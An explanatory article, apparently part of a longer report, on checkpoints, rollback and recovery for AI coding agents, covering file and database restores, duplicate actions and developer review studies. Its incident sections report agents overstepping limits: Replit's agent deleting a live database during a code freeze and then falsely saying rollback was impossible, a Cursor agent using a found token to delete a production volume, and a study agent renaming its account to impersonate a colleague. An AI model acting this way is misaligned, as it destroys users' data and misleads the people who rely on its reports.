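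Leaving these files out of a snapshot usually does no harm, since the project can regenerate most of them. But a `.env` file may hold the only copy of a password. File backups handle this case better. If an agent overwrites `.env` with its edit tool, Claude Code should have a copy, while Kilo Code's snapshot leaves the file out.

The tools also differ in which files their checkpoints cover. Docker's agent records only the folder it is working in, so if the developer starts it in `shop/web`, it can't restore a file that a command rewrote in `shop/shared`. It takes no snapshots outside a Git repository. Roo Code needs Git installed, but the project doesn't have to be a Git repository. IBM's Bob leaves out files that the project stores with Git LFS, an extension for large files.

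Restoring files also requires a snapshot, and some tools don't create or keep one. In Tabnine's agent, shell commands don't trigger a checkpoint, and the agent makes none in its automatic mode, where nobody is checking each step. Kilo Code deletes old snapshot data after about seven days, even if a session still refers to it. Without a snapshot, it rewinds the conversation but leaves the changed files on disk and displays a warning. The command-line version of Kiro removes its shadow repository when the session ends.

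The table shows what each design would normally restore, with an ordinary Git commit for comparison:

| What the agent did | File backup | Shadow Git repository | Commit made before the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a file with an edit tool | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Changed a file from the shell | Usually not restored | Restored | Restored |
| Changed a file through a subagent | Usually not restored in Claude Code | Restored | Restored |
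| Changed an ignored file with an edit tool | Restored | Usually not restored | Not restored |
| Created a file with an edit tool | Deleted | Deleted or kept, depending on the tool | Kept until the developer deletes it |
| Changed a file outside the project from the shell | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |

File backups and shadow repositories therefore miss different files. If a command changes a file outside the project, no design in the table restores it.

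### How a restore removes other work

Suppose the agent edits `export.py` at 10:00, and the tool saves a copy of the file first. At 10:20 the developer fixes a rounding error elsewhere in the file. At 10:40 they restore the checkpoint because they dislike the agent's edit. The tool puts back the saved copy, which removes the rounding fix along with the agent's edit. If the developer had made the fix at 9:50, it would have survived because the copy would have included it.

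In *Never lose your way*, which introduced Kiro's checkpoints, Vogel and Kiuna warned about such losses and told developers to use version control if they or other tools edit files while the agent is working. Restoring a checkpoint in Roo Code also overwrites the developer's unsaved work.

A tool could avoid most of these losses by reversing only the lines the agent changed. Git's `revert` command does this for a commit, and it stops and reports a conflict if someone has since changed the same lines. Copying back a whole file is simpler and never causes a conflict, but the developer gets no warning that the rounding fix will be erased.

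It can be hard to find out what a tool will do with manual edits. In its 2025 documentation, Cursor said that checkpoints tracked only the agent's changes and advised against using them for anything else. When a user asked about checkpoints in Cursor 3, Cursor's staff said that a restore rolls back "all file changes" to the time of the prompt. A developer who read both statements could not be sure whether the rounding fix would survive.

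Agents that share a folder can undo each other's work in the same way. Suppose a second agent adds a currency column to `export.py` and creates `currency.py` while the first is doing the rename. If the developer restores the first agent's file backups, `export.py` may lose the column while `currency.py` stays. Restoring a snapshot of the whole folder could remove both changes.

A Cursor user reported that undoing one agent's changes had undone the work of every active agent (*In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*). Cursor's staff called it a "critical regression" and suggested a newer version, so they evidently meant undo to apply to one agent at a time. Separate worktrees avoid the problem, and Kilo Code keeps a separate snapshot repository for each worktree.

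### Reports of restores that failed or deleted files

The reports in this part come from users on the makers' forums, and nobody independent has verified them. Staff have confirmed some of the faults as bugs, but the threads don't show how often restores fail.

Restoring a checkpoint sometimes left the files unchanged. A user of Cursor 2.5.20 reported in *Keep / Undo buttons missing and “Discard to checkpoint” not reverting changes* that discarding changes back to a checkpoint left the agent's edits in place. Another user in the thread had lost code the same way on Windows, though restores worked on their Mac. A staff member traced both cases to a bug that stopped the editor from showing the agent's edits as diffs. The Keep and Undo buttons then disappeared and the restore failed, although the chat appeared to have gone back. Staff gave the same explanation in *Chat Checkpoints don't revert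 code properly*.

After such a failure, a developer who trusts the chat might ask for the same feature again and end up with two versions of it.

Other users lost files. In *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file*, Cursor's staff confirmed that Undo or Reject could sometimes delete a whole file instead of reversing the changes in it. *Critical Data Loss Bug* describes a worse case, reported by a user working on a remote computer. After they clicked Undo on one modified file, files from the agent's earlier work reappeared in the list of changes and then vanished from the disk, including some that had never been in Git. Staff replied that they were already tracking the problem, and that on remote computers an undo could extend to the agent session's earlier state.

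In *Remote-SSH physically deletes recently-edited tracked files when a second client connects*, a user reports that clicking Restore Checkpoint on an old chat similarly made five recently edited files disappear, although they had nothing to do with that chat. Git's log showed no reset or checkout around that time. Cursor's staff agreed that Git wasn't responsible and called the deletion a bug.

The user suspected that Cursor was comparing recent files with an outdated or empty snapshot. Staff didn't confirm this, but it would explain the result. Restores often delete files that aren't in the snapshot, on the assumption that the agent created them later, so restoring from a mistakenly empty snapshot could delete every file.

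Some users lost files without asking for a restore. *Remote-SSH reconnect triggers mass Undo Create Diff* (2026) describes a user whose connection to a remote computer dropped on July 29 and came back. About two seconds after Cursor's server restarted, the editor recorded 56 operations labelled "Undo Create Diff". Most of the affected files came back intact after a second reconnection, but new files that the agent had written in a Git-ignored folder stayed deleted. The user recovered them from Local History, the editor's record of each file's saved versions. Another user in the thread found no such record for many of their files. Cursor staff said the company was working on the problem but gave no date for a fix.

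A restore may also be impossible to reverse. In August 2025, a Cursor user reported in *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history* that they couldn't undo a restore, although the confirmation message read "you can always undo this later". Cursor's forum listed new complaints about checkpoints and rollback well into September 2026.

An Antigravity user complained in *Bug Report* that Restore offered to delete files from later turns instead of returning their earlier contents. Deletion is right only for files that didn't exist at the chosen point, and the report doesn't distinguish those from files that did. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 reported that Undo then did nothing and gave no error. A forum reply said the problem couldn't be reproduced. If Antigravity tracks only changes made by its edit tools, as Claude Code does, it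 wouldn't have saved copies for undoing a script's changes.

### Files that agents deleted with commands

The best-known cases of lost files involve commands, which file backups don't cover. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, to reorganize a folder. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent's command to create a new folder failed, but the agent still tried to move the files there and overwrote all but one of them. When the destination folder is missing, a move command can use the folder's name as a new name for the file, so each file replaces the one before. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes Mashable's coverage, which also rests on Gupta's account.

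A snapshot of the folder before the first move would probably have saved Gupta's files, unless Git was ignoring them. Gemini CLI can take such snapshots, but a copy of its documentation lists the feature as off by default. Turning it on might not have been enough, because Gemini CLI may also skip the snapshot before a shell command. Tabnine does, and its checkpoints save the same three things as Gemini CLI's (the files, the conversation and the next tool call).

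On November 27, 2025, a user identified as Tassos M reported a larger loss in Antigravity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records that the agent was trying to clear a project's cache when it ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D: drive without asking for confirmation. The user said attempts to recover the files had largely failed. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* attributes the deletion to the agent's Turbo mode. A Google spokesperson said the company was investigating, according to a press report stored by the AI Incident Database.

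File backups would have been almost useless to Tassos M, because they cover only files that an edit tool has touched, and most of the drive's files hadn't been. A shadow repository on another drive could have restored the project's own files, except ignored ones, but nothing else on D:. Requiring approval before the command ran had a better chance of preventing the loss, since the command was short and named the whole drive.

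Users reported more such losses in 2026, but these reports have not been independently confirmed. One user wrote in *CRITICAL BUG* that Antigravity had wiped their C: drive on July 21. Alves reported in *Antigravity Delete My C* that a deletion had also removed Git folders with recent commits. A Google employee apologized and passed the report to the company's internal teams.

A Cursor user's agent wrote a test that deleted their project's data folder. Requiring approval wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the command to approve would have been an ordinary `deno test`, as the user explained in *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint*. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, Git was ignoring the folder, and the earliest surviving Windows snapshot of the disk was made about five hours too late. The user recovered only one chat character, which had its own GitHub repository and a backup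 outside the project.

### What ordinary commits add

In several of these threads, Cursor's staff advised users to make a Git commit before each agent session. Such a commit preserves the nine test files no matter what changes them later, and it doesn't depend on the editor's record of the agent's edits. When Cursor deleted files that the user had committed, Git could still restore the committed versions. In *First class support for temporary changes*, a thread started by Kleiner, another user said that checkpoints had often restored only some changes, especially after manual edits. That user now commits before each chat and after every step. Staff agreed that Git was the "more robust option".

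Commits also let the developer remove the agent's work without losing their own. If the agent's edit to `export.py` is in its own commit and the rounding fix is in the next, `git revert` can reverse the agent's commit and keep the fix, provided they changed different lines.

Staff suggested `git checkout -- .` or `git stash` for when a restore fails. By default, neither removes untracked files, so the developer still has to delete any files the agent created. `git checkout -- .` also discards the developer's own unstaged edits, while `git stash` saves them along with the agent's so the developer can recover them.

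Commits only protect work that the developer has committed. In Razumovskiy's thread, *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, staff said Cursor itself had apparently run Git commands that removed uncommitted changes from the working folder. They called it a bug unrelated to checkpoints and expected the changes to be recoverable from the stash. Commits also leave out ignored files, and they disappear if an agent deletes the `.git` folder, as Alves found. Pushing commits to a server protects against that deletion, but ignored files that matter need a separate backup outside the project.

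For the rename, each way back would restore this many of the 15 changed files, assuming the agent made its 14 edits itself and nobody else has touched the files:

| Way back | Files restored |
|---|---|
| Undo on VS Code's pending edits | 6 |
| VS Code checkpoint | 6 |
| Claude Code or Kiro editor checkpoint | 6 |
| Hermes Agent, ordinary restore | Probably 6 |
| Hermes Agent with `--all` | 15 |
| Cline, Docker Agent or Kilo Code checkpoint | 15 |
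| Git commit made before the turn | 15 |

If the checkpoint restored only six files, a developer who committed before the turn can still get the other nine back. `git status` will list the nine test files, and `git restore` followed by their names will return them to the committed versions.

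## Can effects on databases and outside services be undone?

After Git restores all 15 files to their committed versions, the shop's code uses `phone` again, but the column in the development database is still named `contact_phone`. Any changes the agent's request made to the staging service also remain. Whether the developer can undo effects like these depends on what the action destroyed and what somebody saved beforehand.

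### Reversing, compensating, or neither

Some effects are fully reversible. If an agent empties a table by mistake, restoring a backup made just before brings back the rows. Some commands don't need a backup because another command reverses them exactly. For example, renaming a column loses no information, so the developer can rename it back.

Other effects need a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. If an agent charges a customer twice, the shop can refund the second payment. The customer's bank statement will still show the charge and the refund, and the customer may have gone overdrawn before the refund arrived.

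A few effects cannot be undone. If the agent emails all 1,200 customers that their orders are canceled, the shop can send a correction, but by then many people will have read the first message and some will have ordered elsewhere.

Preparation can determine whether an action can be undone. Deleting a database is final if nobody kept a copy, but many providers keep one for a while. Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps with an AI agent, keeps a removed production database (the one with a published app's live data) for seven days, according to Replit's *Production Databases*. After that, nobody can recover it.

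### Transactions and reverse migrations

Databases have their own undo for work in progress. A transaction is a group of commands that take effect together or not at all. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the shop's migration could run inside one:

```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN phone TO contact_phone;
SELECT count(contact_phone) FROM customers;
COMMIT;
```

`BEGIN` opens the transaction. The next line renames the column, and the one after it counts the phone numbers as a check. `COMMIT` makes the change permanent. If the count looked wrong, the agent could send `ROLLBACK` instead to restore the column's old name. PostgreSQL also cancels the transaction if the connection drops before the commit.

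`ROLLBACK` can't undo a transaction after it commits. A migration command normally commits before it exits, so the developer usually can't use `ROLLBACK` by the time they see the finished turn. Holding the transaction open while the developer reads the code isn't practical, because PostgreSQL makes every other query on the table wait. MySQL commits schema changes at once, even inside a transaction.

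Developers therefore often write migrations in pairs, with an up-migration that makes the change and a down-migration that reverses it. For the rename, the down-migration is the same command with the two names swapped. Running it keeps the records of any customers who have signed up since the rename.

A down-migration can't bring back data that the up-migration deleted. Suppose the agent had decided that the shop no longer needed the column:

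```sql
-- up
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;

-- down
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone text;
```

The down-migration would create a column called `phone` with 1,200 empty cells, because the script contains the table's structure but not the phone numbers. Neither the script nor the shop's old code would raise an error, and the old code would show a blank where each number used to be. A developer who checked only that the website loaded would think the undo had worked.

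An agent can cause this loss even when the developer asked it to rename a column. Some tools write migrations automatically by comparing the old and new table definitions, and a renamed column looks the same as one column deleted and another added. The developer can catch the mistake by reading the migration before it runs, but reading it afterward helps only if there is a copy of the data.

### Restoring the data itself

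A nightly backup can return a database only to the previous night. Point-in-time restore is more precise, because it combines a full copy with a log of every change made since:

1. The database writes each change to a log as well as to its own files.
2. The provider regularly saves a full copy of the database and keeps the log.
3. To restore, the provider starts from the last full copy made before the chosen moment.
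4. It then replays the logged changes in order and stops at that moment, for example one second before an agent dropped a table.

Replit lets developers restore every production database to any second in the last seven days, or further back on some plans. It turns this feature on when it creates the database. Lengthening the period later doesn't recover history that Replit didn't keep.

A restore affects the whole database. Suppose an agent deletes a table of product reviews at 10:00 and the shop's owner notices at 14:00, after customers have placed 60 orders. Restoring the database to 9:59 brings back the reviews but removes the orders. Replit warns that a restore can replace newer data. If the provider can restore into a separate database, the owner can copy back only the reviews and keep the orders.

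Copy-on-write storage makes it practical to create a database restore point after every prompt. *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots* (Landgraf and Soto, 2025) describes how Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, does this. Neon stores every change as a difference from the earlier data and never overwrites the old version, so a snapshot is only a reference to the versions that were current when it was taken. Restoring the snapshot points the database back to those versions. The database's address stays the same, so the app can reconnect after a brief interruption.

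Neon can also create a branch, a separate database that starts with the same data as the original and shares storage with it until one of them changes. If the agent had run the shop's migration on a branch, the developer's own database would have kept its `phone` column.

In Neon's demonstration, a platform takes a snapshot of the app's database after each prompt and records it with the matching version of the app's code. The list of snapshots is in a separate database. If it were in the app's own database, returning to an early version would erase the record of later ones.

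The demonstration restores the production database, which suits an app that nobody uses yet. Once an app has customers, restoring an earlier version this way would also delete everything they had entered since that version. Landgraf and Soto's article promotes Neon's product and doesn't discuss this data loss.

### When files and database disagree

The column rename works only if the code and the database use the same name. If the developer restores one without the other, the shop breaks in either direction:

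| Project files | Development database | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restored | Not restored | The code asks for `phone`, which no longer exists |
| Not restored | Restored | The code asks for `contact_phone`, which no longer exists |
| Restored | Reversed with a down-migration | Works, and keeps customers added since |
| Restored | Restored from a copy made before the turn | Works, but loses customers added since |

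The web server that the developer started that morning can make this harder to diagnose, because it still runs the old code from memory. Restoring only the files leaves the server broken, while restoring only the database fixes it until the developer restarts it and it loads the new code.

Landgraf and Soto list three problems with reverting the code but not the database: broken queries, failed migrations and mismatched data. The table shows the broken queries. If the developer then asks the agent to retry the rename, the migration fails because the new script looks for a `phone` column that doesn't exist.

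Mismatched data is the most dangerous of the three because it may produce no error. Suppose an agent changes the shop's prices from pounds to pence, so that 12.50 becomes 1250, and the developer then restores only the old code. The price column has the same name and still contains a number, so the website runs without an error and lists a £12.50 mug at £1,250.

Running the down-migration before restoring the files is safer than doing it afterward. Many projects keep each migration's up and down commands together in a file in the project folder. If the agent created that file during the rename, restoring the checkpoint would probably delete it, and the developer would lose the script for reversing the migration.

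### What Replit's checkpoints include

Replit combines files and database more closely than most editors do. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint saves the project's files, installed packages, settings, conversation and database. Replit creates checkpoints at milestones, such as when the agent finishes a feature, so there may not be one from just before a particular migration.

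By default, a Replit rollback leaves the database unchanged. To restore the development database too, a developer has to select "Database" among the additional options. According to another Replit help page, though, the development database is restored along with the code. The confirmation dialog lists what a rollback will affect, so a developer can check it before confirming.

Leaving the database unchanged by default is sensible. If the agent only changed the color of a button, restoring the database too would throw away test data for no benefit. But if the last few turns included a migration, the default produces the mismatch shown in the table's first row.

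A rollback never changes the production database. To undo a change there, the developer restores the production data to an earlier moment, rolls the app back to a matching checkpoint and publishes it again. The app and its data don't match until all of this is done.

Replit's agent can't modify the production database directly, but when the developer publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production, including deleted columns. If the agent had dropped the `phone` column during development, publishing would also delete real customers' phone numbers. Replit offers a preview, a temporary copy of the production environment, and advises developers to check there that their data has survived.

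### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit separated the two databases after an incident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had spent about nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data during development and called this "unacceptable".

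SaaStr attributes much of the damage to the app's preview and live versions sharing one database, which Lemkin's team hadn't realized. An agent testing its code was therefore working on the real records.

After the deletion, the agent claimed that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual.

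Before the incident, Replit had launched App History, which saved an app's data along with its code at each checkpoint, according to Neon, the storage provider. The capability therefore existed when the agent denied it. SaaStr blamed the false answer partly on the agent not having access to Replit's internal documentation, which Replit then provided. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

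A model can generate an answer about recovery without having checked what backups exist. A developer who believes a wrong answer may start rebuilding the data by hand, or keep using the damaged database until the backup they need expires. The provider's recovery page and support staff are better sources.

Replit's other changes included a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a code freeze, because once a user leaves that mode, the agent has permission to change things again.

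### PocketOS and the 48-hour window

A similar deletion affected PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, on April 24, 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor's agent working on a routine task in the staging environment. When a password or key didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database's files.

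Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own explanation. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion request directly to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens with narrower access.

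A person who deletes a volume on Railway's website has 48 hours to undo it. Deletions through the API took effect immediately, and they also made the volume's backups look unavailable on the website.

Railway's first messages to PocketOS indicated that the data was lost (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Crane then contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who confirmed to ABC News that his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). The day before he announced the recovery, Crane had posted a timeline of events that already covered 30 hours. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not customers set up their own.

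Another Railway customer had a different experience 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer explained that they had used the same API request to delete one of two volumes and had picked the one with their production data. They asked whether Railway had any backup. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made on the website. The reply didn't mention disaster backups, so it isn't clear whether Railway had a usable copy of the volume.

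Customers in this position should therefore ask specifically about disaster backups. But they can't count on a backup that only the provider can reach, because the provider decides whether and how quickly to use it. Keeping a copy with a different provider, under a password the agent can't find, avoids this problem.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and to the backups. This protects users who notice within two days that an agent has deleted the wrong thing. A token limited to the staging environment couldn't have deleted the production volume.

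### Offsetting what nobody can reverse

A database provider can keep old versions because it controls the storage. Most outside services give developers no access to their storage, so a developer has to request a new action that offsets the old one. If the agent's request to the staging service created a test customer, the developer can send another request to delete it, provided the service allows deletion and the developer knows the customer's number.

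That number may appear only in the conversation with the agent. If the developer rewinds the conversation along with the files, they lose the tool call and its result, which are the easiest way to find out what to clean up. Writing down the outside effects before restoring a checkpoint takes a minute and avoids this.

Compensating actions usually work best in reverse order. If an agent creates a customer account, charges it and books a delivery, the developer should cancel the delivery, refund the payment and then close the account. Closing the account first might leave no account to refund.

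Some effects are hard to offset because nobody notices them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent, logged in to the company's chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It sent its question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The account still had its new name when the run ended, and returning the agent to an earlier point in the conversation wouldn't have changed it back.

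Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether 95 failed runs of agent systems could have been fixed by restoring the agent's own state to just before its first mistake. According to these judgments, a restore would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 others the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. The figures are a rough guide at best, because a single instance of the model judged each run and most runs came from question-answering tasks rather than programming. They suggest that even a perfect restore often needs to come with a corrected instruction.

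### Repeating an action after a restore

Restoring a saved state can also cause new effects. In the school's laptop purchase, for example, the restored agent might order a second laptop.

Programmers have long handled repeated requests by attaching a unique number to each one. If the connection fails and a program resends a payment request with the same number, the bank recognizes the number and returns the first result without paying twice. This works because an ordinary program sends an identical request on its second try.

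An agent doesn't reliably repeat a request exactly, because the language model writes it afresh each time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. After the software returns it to a checkpoint from before the transfer, the agent makes the transfer again with a new number, and the bank treats it as a second payment. Each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't guarantee identical requests, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

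The researchers tested this with Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the 10 without a restore did. The test used one model and a checkpoint deliberately placed just before the payment, so it shows that duplicates happen readily under those conditions, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

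A manager's one-time approval may look unused in the restored conversation even though the agent has already used it. The service that accepts the approval therefore has to keep its own list of used approvals and refuse them a second time.

Zheng and colleagues also collected complaints from users and developers of 12 agent products and toolkits, at least 45 in total. At least eight were about tools running again when an agent resumed in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. Five were about CrewAI, another toolkit, where some users found that emails went out twice. No product in the survey guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

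The total overstates how often restoring a checkpoint is to blame. The four reports for Cursor are about undo reverting the work of unrelated agents, and several entries for other products concern ordinary retries or an agent that started twice. The reports show that duplicate actions are a widespread fault in agent software and that restores are one cause.

### Replay or fork

*ACRFence* proposes a rule for what should happen when a restored agent contacts a service. A program between the agent and its tools would keep a log of every irreversible action, which a restore wouldn't erase. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log:

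- **Same action:** If only details such as the reference number differ, the program returns the recorded result and sends nothing. The researchers call this replay.
- **Different action:** If the amount or the recipient has changed, the program blocks the request and shows the earlier one. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch, or fork.
- **Used approval:** If the request relies on an approval that the agent has already used, the program informs the agent before it sends anything.

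Suppose the staging request in the rename created a test customer, and the developer then restores the checkpoint and asks for the rename again. The agent would send a nearly identical request, the program would return the answer to the first request, and the staging service would have one test customer instead of two.

Replay can also give a wrong answer. If the staging service had rejected the new field name and a colleague had since fixed it, the program would return the old rejection. If a person wanted to send a second $500 to the same recipient after a restore, the program could return the first receipt without sending the money. The researchers haven't yet built the program, and they acknowledge that the model comparing the requests could misjudge them.

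*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, the later paper by Zheng and colleagues with the laptop purchase, gives a reason to doubt that comparing requests is enough. If the log contains "approve purchase 42" and a restored agent makes the same request, it may be a repeat that should reuse the existing approval, or the task may call for a separate one. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with the same requests, actions and approvals can need opposite answers about whether to reuse an approval, depending on which request belongs to which action. The system therefore has to store those links when the agent acts, because nobody can reliably work them out from the wording afterward.

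They also describe an exact check for whether a restore is safe:

1. The system lists every way the task could still finish, given what the agent has already done.
2. It removes any that would break a rule, such as paying two suppliers for one laptop.
3. It also removes any that could make it impossible to reach a result that somebody still requires.
4. If any remain, the system allows the restore and permits only those. If none remain, it refuses and produces a proof that no safe way exists.

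The check's result can go out of date. If another part of the agent's work uses an approval while the check is running, the system has to check again before it changes anything. Allowing fewer actions doesn't always make a restore safer. If the school still wants the option of buying from the second supplier, a restore that quietly drops that option fails the check, even though every remaining step obeys the purchasing rules.

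The researchers verified the core of the method with a proof checker and ran 19 tests of their software. The method assumes that every tool request passes through the checking system and that someone has written down the task's rules and required results. A school or bank might write these down for purchases, but few developers would do so just to rename a database column.

Coding agents can also bypass any check that covers only registered tools, because they can contact services from the shell. The PocketOS deletion was a single `curl` command, which sends a request over the internet, so a checker would have had to inspect commands or network traffic to notice it. There is still little research on these problems. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found far more on storing and retrieving that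 information than on recovering from mistakes, and described rollback as "the rarest capability".

Until editors include such checks, the developer has to supply the missing record. After restoring the rename, the developer could state in the next prompt that the database already has `contact_phone` and that the staging service has already received one test request, and tell the agent to ask before contacting the service again. The agent may still send a second request, so blocking its access to the service before it resumes is safer if the first request had an effect that matters.

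## Do developers read what they accept?

Editors record a click on Keep, but not whether the developer read the hunk first. Researchers have therefore watched people work with an agent that makes deliberate mistakes, asked developers about their habits, and counted approvals and reviews in the records of toolmakers and companies. These methods measure different things, because a developer can read a change closely and still miss its mistakes.

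### An agent that makes mistakes on purpose

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's changes went straight into the file, as they do in most editors. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Their code had to pass ready-made tests before they could move on, and the researchers told them that these tests covered only basic functions.

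In two of the six tasks, the agent's first version was correct. In two others it failed the tests, and a comment explained why. In the last two it contained a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the tests.

Participants readily spotted the visible failures, and they couldn't finish those tasks until the tests passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect:

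| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Add up a member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the last step | 6 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Used a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's status | Used the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
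| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |

In the last defect, the agent had written `<=` where the code needed `<`, so a class ending at 10:00 and one starting at 10:00 became a single class. A developer could read and understand that line and still approve it unless they thought of back-to-back classes.

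In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. A developer who rereads code only when unsure would therefore have skipped rereading it in most of the tasks where they missed a defect.

Participants judged their own effort somewhat better. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. They also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, although some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

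### Checking the wrong thing

Few participants accepted the agent's work without checking it at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

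Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.

The largest drop was between the first two stages. In 23 attempts, participants did only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. Even a sensible test could miss the defect. In the task with the ignored refunds, a test with a canceled charge would pass because the agent had handled cancellations correctly. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, since the total should be zero. In five attempts, participants had the revealing output on their screens but didn't realize what it meant.

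More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with coding agents made no measurable difference, so using agents frequently doesn't seem to teach people how to check them.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better aimed. One said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Developers rarely get such feedback at work, because nobody tells them about a silent defect until it causes trouble.

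A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference may not hold in a larger study.

The 39% figure can't be taken as a rate for working developers, because the tasks were single functions with planted defects, the participants averaged 25 years old, and some said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. But the agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks, which should have made people warier than they would be with a more reliable agent. The more general finding is that most people checked something and most defects still got through.

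### Careful with code, quick with commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. When asked how they review an agent's code, 56% said they inspect diffs and 63% said they compare the result with the requirements. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code.

In the survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep pace with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

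The survey also asked about action approval, which is a different task from code review. A reviewer has a finished text to read and can return to it the next day. To approve an action, the developer has to predict what a command will do while the agent waits mid-task, and the effects may never appear in a diff. In the column rename, a developer could read all 14 hunks carefully and still approve the migration at a glance, although the migration is what breaks the running server.

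Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review. Of the developers who said they carefully review most or all code, 61% said they often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The 61% can sound worse than it is because it includes anyone who often approves just one type of action, such as web access, without careful review. For any single type, the share of all respondents ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Agents also differ in what they ask permission for, and the researchers didn't ask which commands people had approved in advance.

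People with one reviewing habit, inspecting diffs, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to database or production settings, without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely.

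Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Wu and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, so the sample isn't random. Nearly two-thirds lived in the United States. The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 responses, mostly because people had finished too quickly to have answered carefully.

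The answers are also all self-reported, and developers can misjudge their own work. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the tools date from early 2025. By early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But the developers' mistaken impression is still a good reason to compare surveys with records of what people did.

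### What Claude Code's records show

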